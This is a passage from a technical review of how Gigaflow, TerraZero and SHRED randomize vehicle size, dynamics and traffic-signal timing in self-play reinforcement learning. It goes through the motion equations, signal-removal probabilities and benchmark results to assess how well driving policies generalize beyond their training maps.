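# Randomizing vehicle size, dynamics and traffic signals to train driving policies that work beyond their training maps

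## Driving policies, simulation and overfitting to maps

A driving policy is a function that turns what a vehicle observes into its next control action. In current research the function is usually a neural network, and developers train it largely in simulation, where crashes do no harm and one computer can simulate thousands of roads at once. A policy may drive the same few simulated maps millions of times, learn their peculiarities and then fail on other roads. One remedy is to add maps. Another is domain randomization, which varies the simulator's parameters at random during training so that the policy must handle a range of conditions. In each episode, for example, a vehicle may have a new length and width, respond differently to throttle and steering, and meet traffic lights that change at unusual intervals or do not work. Policies trained this way now drive well on roads outside their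 training maps, but it is hard to tell how much of that success comes from the randomization and how much from the maps, the reward or the amount of practice.

### Reinforcement learning and self-play

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The simulator places a vehicle on a road and gives the policy an observation. The policy returns an action, and the simulator moves the vehicle and returns a number called the reward. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Gigaflow. Its reward is positive for reaching a destination and negative for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration and crossing a stop line on red. Every 0.3 seconds the policy picks one of twelve actions, each combining one of four rates of change in forward acceleration with one of three in sideways acceleration. An episode runs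 from the vehicle's placement to the next reset and lasts up to six minutes.

The policy is trained to maximize the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Gigaflow sets γ to 0.999, so a reward five minutes away still counts for about 37% of an immediate one. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected return from each situation. The training algorithm makes an action more probable in similar situations when it turns out better than the critic's estimate, and less probable when it turns out worse. Training uses no examples of good driving. In one diagnostic scene, an obstruction forced several highway lanes into one. After 100 million training steps, the Gigaflow vehicles left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions but could not merge across several lanes. After 100 billion, all of them got through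 reliably.

Gigaflow trains its driving policy through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which copies of the policy control the surrounding traffic. A single network controls every car, cyclist and pedestrian in the scene and learns from the experience of nearly all of them. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) say the main advantage of self-play is that the traffic improves along with the policy, so the difficulty rises without anyone designing harder lessons. They also warn that identical drivers settle into degenerate, symmetrical conventions. Gigaflow counters this by drawing separate reward weights for each vehicle. Some vehicles drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a rare few will drive against the flow of traffic. The policy receives its own vehicle's weights but not the weights or destinations of nearby vehicles, so it has to learn to handle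 all of these driving styles.

### What the simulator supplies

Gigaflow and TerraZero are object-level simulators, which give the policy the road geometry and the positions, sizes and speeds of objects instead of camera images. They leave out images for speed, because training by self-play takes billions of steps and, according to Wu and colleagues, simulators that render realistic images run at tens of frames per second.

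A Gigaflow vehicle observes its own speed, steering angle, dimensions and offset from the lane center. It also observes up to 20 road users within 200 meters, nearby stop lines and traffic lights, and two sets of map points. One set has points every 40 meters along the lanes, each with its distance to the destination. The other marks the nearest road edges about every meter. TerraZero supplies less information: up to 20 road users within 50 meters, up to 200 road segments, and the state of each traffic light (red, yellow, green or off/unknown).

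A policy trained on such inputs cannot drive a physical car by itself, because another system must first turn camera or lidar data into a list of objects. The policy can still memorize the shape of the road, but not building façades or billboards, which the abstraction leaves out.

### Overfitting to maps

Fixed signal timing can mean that the light at a junction is nearly always red when a vehicle arrives. The policy receives the color of the light and several dozen points tracing the road edge, in an arrangement that occurs nowhere else on the map. On the training map, a policy that brakes whenever that arrangement appears earns almost the same reward as one that brakes for red. However, it stops the car for no reason when the light at that junction is green, and it may not stop the car at all at a red light in another town.

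A policy overfits to maps when it relies on features that predict reward only on the training maps, as in this invented case. The usual measure is the generalization gap, the difference between performance in training conditions and in unseen ones. A policy can overfit to vehicles as well as signals. If every simulated car has the same length and turning circle, the policy can learn a fixed steering pattern for each corner, and that pattern will put a longer vehicle over the curb.

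Wu and colleagues trained a policy only on maps of US cities, where traffic keeps right, and ran it in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. It scored 0.747 for realism there, against 0.748 for a policy whose training maps included Singapore. A policy that had memorized "keep right" should have scored much lower. The test is somewhat easier than it sounds, because every vehicle starts from its recorded position, already in a left-hand lane, and the simulation runs for only eight seconds, but the result is still evidence against the crudest form of memorization.

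### Where domain randomization comes from

The idea of domain randomization predates the term. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces it to Jakobi, who proposed in 1997 that evolved robot controllers would be more robust if the designer completely randomized every aspect of the simulator that had no basis in reality and slightly randomized the rest.

The modern version began with images. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects on a table from a single camera picture, using only crude simulated pictures. Each had randomized lighting, camera position and distracting objects, along with random, deliberately unrealistic textures. They hypothesized that with enough variety in simulation, real images would be just one more variation for the network. The network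 located real objects to within 1.5 cm on average, compared with an error of 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated pictures, so a generalization gap of about a centimeter remained. In an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its effect, the number of distinct textures and the randomized camera position both mattered to some degree, while random noise added to the images made no difference. Variety therefore helps only when it affects something that differs between training and use.

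Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, moved the method from appearance to dynamics, the rules that turn control actions into motion. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target. The simulator had 95 random parameters, among them the mass of each arm segment, the friction of the puck and the delay between actions, and it drew most of them afresh at the start of each episode and then held them fixed. The policy maximized an average over all these worlds:

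E_μ [ E_τ [ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … ] ]

Here μ is one draw of the parameters, τ is the resulting sequence of states s and actions a, and r is the reward. A behavior that works at only one value of friction adds little to this average. The motive for randomization was similar to the concern about overfitting to maps, since learned policies tend to exploit quirks of a simulator in ways that fail on hardware.

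On the real arm, nobody could give the policy the true friction, so Peng and colleagues gave the network a memory that let it infer the dynamics from how the arm and puck had responded so far. The two driving systems use a more direct method called conditioning, in which the policy receives the randomized parameters of its own vehicle as an input and can adapt its driving to them. One network can then steer a narrow car past an obstacle and take a long one through a three-point turn. Conditioning assumes that somebody knows these parameters when the policy is in use, but a vehicle's exact response to the throttle is harder to determine than its length.

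Both robotics studies aimed to close the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation controls a physical machine. The driving work mostly uses randomization to help policies transfer from some simulated maps to others, and success at one kind of transfer is weak evidence of success at the other. Even in robotics, randomizing dynamics is not always enough. In *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a survey that leaves out autonomous driving, He and Xu (2026) cite a four-legged robot whose developers first had to improve their model of the motors, and then randomized only what remained uncertain.

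### Gigaflow and TerraZero

Gigaflow trains one shared policy on eight maps derived from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with artificial towns. The maps hold between 4 and 40 km of road each and 136 km in all. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues rescale, shear, flip or reflect them to make 128 variants. A training run simulates 38,400 worlds in parallel, with up to 150 vehicles in each, and takes just under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. In that time the vehicles cover 1.6 billion km, an average of about 12 million passes over each kilometer of the original network. Training this long on so few maps could lead the policy to memorize them. The developers credit heavy randomization of the traffic lights with preventing that, and they also randomize vehicle size and dynamics. The policy and its critic have about three million parameters each, which is small by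 current standards, and they train without any recordings of human driving.

TerraZero, which the vehicle-software company Applied Intuition presented in July 2026, uses far more road maps than Gigaflow. Wu and colleagues take map geometry from three sources: the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with about 487,000 short scenes for training; nuPlan, with about 262,000 scenes from four cities; and five CARLA towns. They ignore the recorded driving and fill the maps with randomly placed vehicles. The simulated scenes include vehicles driven by copies of the policy, rule-based cars, parked vehicles, crash sites, construction zones and jaywalking pedestrians. As in Gigaflow, sizes, dynamics and reward weights vary from episode to episode, but trucks, cars, cyclists and pedestrians no longer all share one motion model. Wu and colleagues use each map source for a different purpose. The driving policy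 they submit to planning benchmarks trained only on nuPlan maps, a second policy for simulating whole traffic scenes trained on Waymo maps, and the CARLA towns serve only in a separate transfer experiment.

### The benchmarks

Five tests recur in the evidence. All are closed-loop, meaning that the policy's actions change what happens next, whereas an open-loop test only compares the policy's output with a recording. Developers often report the results as zero-shot, meaning that the policy had no further training in the new setting.

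| Test | Source of the maps | Control of the other road users | System tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Artificial towns | Rule-based vehicles, plus scripted events | Gigaflow |
| nuPlan val14 | Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore | Car-following rule; pedestrians replay recordings | Both |
| InterPlan | Edited nuPlan scenes | Reactive traffic | TerraZero |
| Waymax | Waymo recordings from several US cities | Recorded paths, with speed set by a car-following rule | Gigaflow |
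| WOSAC | Waymo recordings | Mostly the policy under test | Both |

CARLA tests driving on long routes of 1 to 3 km, which take several minutes and include hazards modeled on a US government typology of situations that precede crashes, such as a pedestrian darting into the road. The score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions, and the penalty for running a red light is nearly as large as the one for hitting another vehicle. The traffic and hazards on these routes are new to Gigaflow, but the towns belong to the same family as its training maps, so a high score is weak evidence that it generalizes to new roads.

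Val14 is a selection of 14 common types of scene from nuPlan's recordings of human driving, such as turns and merges in city traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran 1,118 scenes, each lasting seconds and covering less than 100 meters. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, direction of travel, progress, time to collision, speed limits and comfort. It takes no account of red lights. A policy can therefore top val14 without proving that it obeys signals, an awkward property in a test of signal randomization. The maps, objects and signal states are sensor-derived data, reconstructed from the recordings of real vehicles with the errors this brings. The surrounding cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets acceleration to

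a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

where a is the acceleration limit, v the current speed, v₀ the desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the safe gap. Such cars speed up on an open road and brake as the gap closes, and they are more uniform than human drivers. Val14 also asks different things of the two systems. Gigaflow meets real city maps for the first time, whereas TerraZero's driving policy has trained on maps from the same dataset.

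InterPlan uses the same score but modifies nuPlan scenes to create situations that are rare in val14: construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers, a stopped vehicle to edge around, overtaking against oncoming traffic, and lane changes at three traffic densities. The official set has only 80 scenes, and a larger one has 335. Training for TerraZero includes generated construction zones, accident sites and jaywalkers, so InterPlan measures TerraZero's skill in rare situations more than its ability to handle wholly unfamiliar ones.

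Waymax is a simulator that starts from recorded Waymo scenes and has the tested policy drive one of the cars. Its 44,097 validation scenes each last eight seconds and use small maps with incomplete road networks. It measures collisions, departures from the road, progress and distance from the human driver's path, but has no official overall score. In their comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues calculate a single Waymax score with their own formula, which multiplies progress by a success rate based on collisions and road departures.

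The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC) tests whether simulated traffic behaves like real traffic. Entrants receive the first 1.1 seconds of a recorded scene and must simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, for up to 128 road users. The score reflects how probable the recorded motion, interactions and road positions are under those simulations. A policy trained to avoid collisions and stay on the road loses points when a recorded car appears to touch another or a recorded pedestrian walks off the road, because a faithful simulation should reproduce both. Gigaflow's entry used a scripted controller for pedestrians, while TerraZero's policy controlled them along with the vehicles and cyclists.

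## Randomizing vehicle size and dynamics

In Gigaflow, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues draw a length, a width and four coefficients for each road user at the start of an episode and keep them fixed until it ends. Length and width determine how much room the vehicle takes up and how tightly it can turn. The coefficients set its response to throttle and steering, its maximum acceleration and its top speed. TerraZero draws the same four coefficients from wider ranges.

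### Length, width and wheelbase

Gigaflow draws a vehicle's length uniformly between 0.8 and 7 m and, independently, its width uniformly between 0.8 and 3 m. If the width exceeds the length, the simulator reduces it to the length. The wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles, is always 0.6 times the length. The smallest vehicles take up about as much room as a pedestrian and the largest about as much as a delivery truck.

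These draws do not match the mix of vehicles on real roads. About 18% of them hit the cap on width, which makes the body exactly square. Only about 15% are between 3.5 and 5.5 m long and between 1.5 and 2.5 m wide, a generous range for ordinary cars. Others have shapes that no manufacturer sells, such as 7 m long by 0.8 m wide. Domain randomization can still work with such shapes, because the training range has to include real vehicles but need not match how common they are. However, much of the training is on vehicles that the policy will never have to drive.

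The mix of vehicle sizes on the simulated roads probably differs a little from these formulas. To place a vehicle, Gigaflow draws a location, a heading and the dimensions together, then discards the draw if any part of the vehicle extends beyond the road. Long vehicles at an angle to the road must fail this check more often than short ones. The developers correct for the resulting surplus of vehicles on wide roads but mention no correction for size.

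Changing a vehicle's width changes the driving task even on a familiar street. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a car 2 m wide has 75 cm to spare on each side, while a vehicle 3 m wide has only 25 cm. A policy that habitually cuts a particular corner by half a meter will stay in the lane with the narrower vehicle but cross the line with the wider one.

The upper limit of 7 m leaves out buses and most heavy trucks. When a longer vehicle appears in a test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues represent it as several smaller boxes, such as one for a truck's cab and one for its trailer. This helps the policy avoid a semi-truck but gives it no practice driving one. Their long test of self-play traffic, in which vehicles covered about 3 million km between incidents, used only vehicles 2 to 5.5 m long and 1.5 to 2.5 m wide. The 3 million km figure therefore applies to roughly car-sized vehicles, not the full range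 of sizes seen in training.

### From an action to a movement

Gigaflow moves all road users with a bicycle model controlled by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The model treats the two front wheels as one steered wheel and the two rear wheels as one unsteered wheel, and assumes that neither slips sideways. Each of the policy's twelve actions combines a forward jerk of −15, −4, 0 or 4 m/s³ with a sideways jerk of −4, 0 or 4 m/s³. The vehicle therefore cannot switch instantly from full throttle to full braking, or from a left turn to a right turn.

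Every 0.3 seconds the simulator first updates the two accelerations:

a_long ← a_long + C_throttle · j_long · Δt

a_lat ← a_lat + C_steer · j_lat · Δt

Here a_long and a_lat are the forward and sideways accelerations, j_long and j_lat are the commanded jerks, and Δt is the 0.3-second step. C_throttle and C_steer are two of the four random coefficients. The simulator then limits the forward acceleration to between −5 and 2.5 · C_acc m/s² and the sideways acceleration to between −4 and 4 m/s². It computes the new speed from the average of the old and new accelerations and limits it to between −2 m/s (in reverse) and 20 · C_vel m/s. If an acceleration or the speed would change sign, the simulator sets it to zero for that step. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that this made it easier for vehicles to wait in place or hold a constant speed.

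The sideways acceleration must then become a steering angle. A vehicle at speed v with sideways acceleration a_lat follows a curve with curvature

κ = a_lat / v²

and the front wheel must point at an angle

φ = arctan(κ · L)

where L is the wheelbase. The simulator lets this angle change by at most 0.6 radians per second and caps it at 0.55 radians, about 32 degrees. If either limit applies, the vehicle cannot follow the curve that the policy asked for, so the simulator recalculates the curvature as tan(φ) / L. Finally it moves the vehicle along the arc.

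### What the random coefficients change

All four coefficients come from the same kind of distribution:

X(a) = 0.5 · U(1/a, 1) + 0.5 · U(1, a)

U(p, q) means that every value between p and q is equally likely. The simulator in effect chooses with equal probability whether the coefficient will be below or above 1, then picks a value on that side. This mixture puts half the vehicles on each side of the default, whereas a single uniform range from 1/1.5 to 1.5 would put 60% of them above it, because the range is wider above 1.

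C_throttle and C_steer come from X(1.25), so the quickest vehicles respond about 1.6 times as strongly to a command as the slowest. Suppose a vehicle enters a bend at 10 m/s and needs the full sideways acceleration of 4 m/s². It reaches that acceleration in three steps with the quickest steering response and five with the slowest. The vehicle travels 6 m during the two extra steps, so a policy that always began to steer at the same point would run wide in some vehicles.

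C_acc and C_vel are drawn from X(1.5), so the forward acceleration limit ranges from 1.7 to 3.75 m/s² and the top speed from 13 to 30 m/s (48 to 108 km/h). Ignoring the time acceleration takes to build up, the weakest vehicle needs six seconds to reach 10 m/s from rest and the strongest needs 2.7. A gap in traffic that is long enough for the strongest vehicle can therefore be too short for the weakest. The draws don't depend on size, so even a pedestrian-sized body can have a top speed of 108 km/h.

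None of the four coefficients affects the tightest turn at low speed. That depends on the wheelbase, and so on the randomized length:

turning radius = L / tan(0.55)

A car 4.5 m long has a wheelbase of 2.7 m and a turning radius of about 4.4 m. A vehicle 7 m long has a wheelbase of 4.2 m and a turning radius of about 6.9 m. A U-turn moves the car about 8.8 m sideways and the longer vehicle about 13.7 m, and the corners of the body need some extra room. On a road 11 m wide, the car can turn around in one sweep, but the longer vehicle cannot.

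At higher speeds the difference disappears, because the limit on sideways acceleration sets the minimum radius at v²/4 for every vehicle, which is 25 m at 10 m/s. This limit becomes the tighter constraint above about 15 km/h for the 4.5 m car and 19 km/h for the 7 m vehicle. Size randomization thus gives the policy varied practice in parking lots, tight corners and U-turns, but on a fast bend a small truck can turn as sharply as a small car.

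Braking varies even less. The limit of 5 m/s² is the same for every road user in every episode, and C_throttle changes only how quickly the braking builds up. From 20 m/s, a vehicle with the quickest response stops in about 43 m and one with the slowest in about 45 m. Real stopping distances depend far more on load, tires and the state of the road. During training, the policy never drives, follows or pulls out in front of a vehicle with weak brakes. The maximum steering angle, the speed at which the wheel turns and the ratio of wheelbase to length are also fixed.

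The bicycle model also leaves out some causes of variation. Its wheels always roll in the direction they point, so it cannot represent a skid on a wet road, and it has no mass that a load could increase. The robot-arm study by Peng and colleagues randomized both mass and friction. Gigaflow adds random noise to the motion at each step, which may make the policy more tolerant of small errors in the model. But this noise is a poor substitute for a heavy load, because it changes from step to step, while a load affects braking in the same way throughout a trip.

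### Wider ranges and separate motion models

TerraZero draws all four coefficients between 0.5 and 1.5, so the most responsive vehicle reacts three times as strongly as the least responsive, and top speeds range from 10 to 30 m/s. Wu and colleagues also draw sizes from separate ranges for cars, trucks and buses, so that long vehicles form their own class in training. They criticize Gigaflow for using one bicycle model for every class and treating trucks as larger versions of the same box.

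In the TerraZero simulator, cars and cyclists follow bicycle models, trucks follow a bicycle model that includes sideways tire forces, and pedestrians follow a unicycle model (explained below). The truck model would address part of the problem with fast bends. However, the configurations that Wu and colleagues give for their two main policies list only jerk control for vehicles, a unicycle model for pedestrians and a simple bicycle model for cyclists, so these policies' benchmark scores are not evidence that including tire forces helps. Wu and colleagues say that randomization does not fully close the gap between simulated and physical vehicles, and name tire friction, suspension and aerodynamics as open problems.

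*SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such type-specific dynamics. Applied Intuition presented the system in October 2026 and trained it in the TerraZero simulator. Its cars and trucks use Gigaflow's equations with TerraZero's wider coefficients. Trucks are up to 12.2 m long, which gives the longest a turning radius of about 12 m.

Pedestrians in SHRED follow the unicycle model, so they move only in the direction they face but can turn at up to 2 radians per second, even when standing still. Their 50 actions are the 49 combinations of seven accelerations and seven turning rates, plus an immediate stop. Cyclists choose an acceleration and a steering angle directly, and half of the options are small corrections. Chang and colleagues randomize cyclists less than cars because bicycles vary less, and they leave the pedestrian coefficients at 1.

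| | Gigaflow, all road users | SHRED, cars and trucks | SHRED, cyclists | SHRED, pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion model | Bicycle, controlled by jerk | Bicycle, controlled by jerk | Bicycle, steered directly | Unicycle |
| Length | 0.8–7 m | 3.5–5.5 m; trucks 6.1–12.2 m | 1.4–2.0 m | 0.65–1.0 m |
| Steering coefficient | 0.8–1.25 | 0.5–1.5 | 0.7–1.3 | Fixed |
| Strongest forward acceleration | 1.7–3.75 m/s² | 1.25–3.75 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
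| Top speed | 13–30 m/s | 10–30 m/s | 7–13 m/s | 3 m/s |
| Strongest braking | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 2 m/s², or an instant stop |

SHRED's ranges rule out pedestrians moving at highway speed, but they do not vary the braking limit within a class, so a 12 m truck still brakes as hard as a small car. A separate model can also introduce errors. SHRED limits a cyclist's steering command to 0.2 radians before applying the coefficient. Its equations then give a 1.7 m bicycle a turning radius of more than 8 m, almost twice that of a 4.5 m car. In Gigaflow, a body of the same length can turn within 1.7 m, which is closer to what a real cyclist can do.

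Chang and colleagues used the 2024 edition of WOSAC to test how much separate dynamics and rewards for different types of road user matter for realistic traffic. The full system scored 0.721. The score fell only to 0.718 when they gave every road user the unicycle dynamics used for pedestrians, and to 0.714 when they kept the separate dynamics but gave everyone the vehicle reward. With both changes, it fell to 0.686, and vehicle realism dropped the most, from 0.742 to 0.699.

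The large drop in the last case is hard to attribute to dynamics, because the version with shared dynamics and rewards also shared parts of the neural network that the full system keeps separate for each type of road user. The choice of shared model matters too, because the unicycle model lets a car turn on the spot. On the 2023 edition, this version scored 0.604, the full system 0.631 and Gigaflow 0.619. Gigaflow also shares one motion model, though it used a scripted controller for pedestrians in that test, so sharing a model does not by itself produce a score as low as 0.604. The first comparison isolates the effect of dynamics best, and there separate dynamics raised the score by 0.003.

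A second experiment tested driving skill. On the official 80 InterPlan scenes, SHRED scored 67.50, while a version that learned to control only vehicles, with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists, scored 54.19. On the larger set of 335 scenes, the scores were closer, at 70.14 and 66.65. Both versions used the same vehicle dynamics, so the gain came from the other road users in training. Learned pedestrians may not be necessary, however, since TerraZero's own driving policy trained with scripted ones and scored 70.87 on the 80 scenes.

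Neither experiment removed the random coefficients, so neither measures what randomization contributes. Wu and colleagues credit the randomized dynamics and reward weights together for their policy's success in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. They did not test this either, because the policies they compared differed only in their training maps. It is also not obvious why practice with a sluggish throttle would teach a car to keep left. A simpler explanation is that the policy's inputs include the direction of each road segment and its reward penalizes driving at an angle to the lane.

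### Telling the policy what it is driving

All three systems condition the policy on randomized vehicle parameters by giving it their values as inputs. Gigaflow provides the vehicle's length and width, its speed and acceleration limits, and its two response coefficients. TerraZero provides the vehicle's dimensions and all four coefficients.

The benefit can be put in a formula. Let J(π, C) be the average return of a policy π in a vehicle with parameters C. A policy that has no memory and cannot see C must settle on a single compromise for all vehicles, and the best it can achieve is

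max_π E_C[J(π, C)]

where E_C is the average over the random vehicles. A policy that knows C can drive each vehicle in the way that suits it, and can achieve

E_C[max_π J(π, C)]

The second quantity is never smaller than the first if the surrounding traffic is the same. They are equal when one way of driving is best for every vehicle, which is nearly true on an open, straight road. They differ most where the right maneuver depends on the vehicle. On the 11 m road, a policy without information about whether it is driving the 4.5 m car or the 7 m vehicle must either risk hitting the curb in the longer one or make an unnecessary three-point turn in the shorter one.

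Cusumano-Towner and colleagues demonstrated this adaptation with a single trained network, changing only the vehicle's dimensions between runs and doing no further training. A slender vehicle squeezed past an obstacle, a compact one with a tight turning circle made a U-turn, and a larger one made a three-point turn.

The demonstration consists of selected scenes and gives no success rates. It also changes both the length given to the policy and the way the vehicle moves. A policy that ignored the length it was given might start a U-turn, get too close to the road edge and reverse, which would also look like a three-point turn. A stricter test would give the policy a false length without changing the vehicle itself.

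The developers used a mild version of this trick in the long self-play test. They gave the policy dimensions for each vehicle that were 10 cm larger on each side than the actual ones, so that it would keep a wider margin. Conditioning makes this practical because an operator can make the policy more careful by changing an input, without retraining it. The developers did not report how much this change alone contributed.

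The same dependence is a weakness if the input is accidentally wrong. A policy that drives the 7 m vehicle but receives a length of 4.5 m would act as if the turning radius were 2.5 m smaller than it is, and would finish a U-turn about 5 m wide of its target. An error this large is unlikely for length but more plausible for the response coefficients, which don't correspond to any single number in a car's specifications.

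The benchmarks are a weak test of this risk, because the policy does not directly control the throttle and steering of an unfamiliar car. In nuPlan, Gigaflow simulates ahead with its own motion model and submits the resulting path. TerraZero's policy also works through nuPlan's standard controller, which steers the simulated car along the planned path. Wu and colleagues choose the coefficients that the policy receives for each benchmark, so in these tests they are more like adjustable settings than measurements of a vehicle.

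### Hidden and inferred parameters

Hiding the parameters from the policy means they don't have to be measured. The policy then has to drive acceptably across the whole range, for instance by braking early and leaving room in turns. This is safer than relying on a wrong value, but it makes the policy more cautious than necessary when the vehicle is better than the worst case, and the excess caution grows as the designer widens the range.

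All three systems already use this design for the dynamics of other road users. A Gigaflow vehicle observes its neighbors' size and speed but not their coefficients, or even their current acceleration. Three seconds after a light turns green, a neighboring car at full throttle may have moved about 7 m or about 17 m, again ignoring the build-up. The policy can't tell which from the car's appearance, so it has to allow for both. Human drivers are in a similar position, and even a developer who intends to drive only one model of car has this reason to randomize dynamics.

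A policy with memory can do better by inferring hidden parameters from experience, as Peng and colleagues' robot arm did. Gigaflow's equations show how this could work. If the policy commands a jerk of 4 m/s³ for 0.3 seconds, the acceleration should rise by 1.2 m/s² at the default setting. If it rises by only 1 m/s², then C_throttle is 1/1.2, or about 0.83. Random noise in the motion makes a single reading unreliable, but the average of several would be close to the true value.

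A vehicle's limits are harder to infer than its responses to the controls. C_acc matters only when the vehicle accelerates as hard as it can, and C_vel only at top speed, so a car could drive in slow traffic for an hour without revealing either. If a designer also randomized the braking limit, the policy would learn its true value only by braking hard, perhaps for the first time in an emergency. The policy should therefore infer quantities that affect driving constantly, such as throttle response, and receive known limits as inputs.

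The memory can be part of the policy, or a separate network can infer the car's dynamics. One such network is a world model, which learns to predict what will happen next from past observations and actions. To predict a sluggish car's motion correctly, it has to represent the sluggishness in some form, and the policy can take that representation as input instead of measured coefficients.

The driving policies in Gigaflow and TerraZero have no memory, so they cannot infer anything from how a vehicle responded a second ago. SHRED combines two of the approaches by giving the policy the coefficients of the road user it controls and adding a long short-term memory, a network component that carries information from one step to the next. Because the policy already receives its own coefficients, the memory is most useful for judging other road users, such as a truck ahead that has been slow to pull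 away from each light. Chang and colleagues did not test a version without the memory, so its contribution is unknown.

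## Randomizing signal timing and availability

Gigaflow gives each traffic light its own random timing in every episode and leaves out about half of the lights. A green light still permits a driver to go, but it gives much less reason than in ordinary traffic to expect the cross traffic to stop. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that real signals include synchronized sets as well as faulty, disabled and badly timed lights. They chose a simple random procedure that covers a wide range of signal behavior, rather than trying to reproduce how often each kind occurs.

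### How long each color lasts

Gigaflow starts from CARLA's default durations and multiplies each one by a random factor, drawn uniformly and independently for every light.

| Color | Typical default | Random factor | Duration in training | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 s | 0.15–5 | 0.3–10 s | 5.15 s |
| Yellow | 3 s | 0.5–0.75 | 1.5–2.25 s | 1.9 s |
| Green | 10 s | 0.1–1 | 1–10 s | 5.5 s |

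One light might therefore stay red for 9 s and green for 2 s, while the light on the cross street stays green for 8 s and red for less than a second. On average, a light that cycles is red about 40% of the time and green about 44%.

The range of yellow durations does not include CARLA's default of 3 s. A vehicle at 20 m/s covers 30 m during the shortest yellow but needs at least 43 m to stop. If it is 35 m from the line when the light turns yellow, it cannot stop in time, and it cannot cross before red without speeding up. With the shortest yellow, this problem arises at speeds above about 13 m/s (47 km/h). With the default yellow, a vehicle at 20 m/s can always either stop or cross in time. Training gives the policy a reason to slow down when a green light may be about to change, but that reason is weaker where yellows last longer.

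### Missing and stuck lights

Gigaflow also removes 20% of individual lights and 20% of light groups, such as all the lights at one junction. In 20% of episodes it switches off every light on the map. Of the lights that remain, 5% are always green. If the three kinds of removal are independent, the probability that a given light is present is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

and the probability that it is present and cycles normally is

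0.512 × 0.95 ≈ 0.486

A given light is therefore present in about 51% of episodes. It cycles normally in about 49% of all episodes and is stuck on green in about 2.6%.

The removals also leave many junctions with only some of their lights. At a junction with four lights, all four are present in about 26% of episodes, none are present in about 36%, and only some approaches have a light in the other 38%. Such partly lit junctions are rare on real roads, but they resemble what a car's computer detects when its cameras miss one of the lights.

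Removing a light only partly resembles hiding it. When Gigaflow removes a light, it also removes the penalty for crossing the line, so the policy learns that it may enter a junction without a light whenever the way is clear. If the simulator hid a working light but kept the penalty, the policy would sometimes lose reward for crossing a line with no visible light, which would give it an incentive to be more careful at such junctions.

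Gigaflow hides part of the map during training by randomly dropping 40% of the road-edge points and 50% of the lane points, but its developers describe no such dropout for signals. TerraZero has an optional noise model, off by default, that adds noise to the policy's observations of itself, other road users and the road, but not of signals.

Gigaflow's training also includes only some kinds of signal faults. Lights can be absent, stuck on green or oddly timed, but they are never stuck on red, and they never flash or show two colors at once. A light stuck on red would complicate this kind of training, because a vehicle that obeyed it could not reach its destination by that route.

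Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, describe a simpler procedure inspired by Gigaflow's. They trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and disabled all the lights in half of the episodes. In the other half, each light started in a random state (off, red, yellow or green) and changed at random times, staying in each state for 0.5 to 10 s. If the four starting states are equally likely, only about 38% of lights show a color at the start of an episode. The policy can learn even less from how long a light has been green, because the changes follow no repeating cycle.

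### What a green light says about cross traffic

At a coordinated junction, the light on the cross street is red whenever a driver going straight has green. In Gigaflow the two lights run independently. Once their cycles have drifted apart, the color of one gives no information about the color of the other:

P(cross street has red | own light is green) = 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.40 ≈ 0.30

Here 0.8 is the probability that the cross street's light is present, given that the driver's own light is. The 0.95 excludes lights stuck on green, and 0.40 is the share of time a cycling light is red. No red light holds back the cross traffic the other 70% or so of the time, when the cross street has a green light (37%), no light (20%) or a yellow light (13%).

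A red light does not guarantee that cross traffic will stop. Gigaflow draws each vehicle's penalty for running a red light uniformly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of drivers have a penalty below 0.1, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching a destination. Up to 5% of vehicles also occasionally fail to detect the others, to imitate inattentive drivers. Up to 10% brake sharply at random moments, partly to imitate drivers who stay put when the light turns green, so the car in front in a queue may not move off.

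A policy trained in this traffic can use its own light to predict whether it will be penalized for crossing, but it has to watch the other vehicles to predict a collision. ASAM's *8.15 Traffic lights*, a chapter in an automotive standard for describing driving scenarios, makes a similar distinction. In the "go" state, traffic that obeys the light may drive. In the "go_exclusive" state, that traffic has the exclusive right to pass, and other crossing traffic has a stop signal. Every green light in Gigaflow means "go" rather than "go_exclusive".

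The policy could in principle also use the cross street's light, since Gigaflow provides the state of nearby signals. TerraZero provides up to 16 stop lines and traffic lights within 100 m, nearest first, which should include the cross street's at most junctions. Human drivers and car cameras can rarely see that light because it faces the cross traffic, so a policy that learned to rely on it in simulation could lose the information on a real road.

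### Why red lasts at most 10 seconds

Reinforcement learning discounts later rewards, so a long red light can make it profitable to break the law. Suppose a vehicle is waiting at a light that will stay red for another T seconds. Let V be the return it could expect from the far side of the junction and w its penalty for crossing on red. Crossing now is worth V − w, while waiting is worth γ^(T/Δt) · V, where γ is the discount and Δt the length of a time step. Waiting is the better choice if

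w > V · (1 − γ^(T/Δt))

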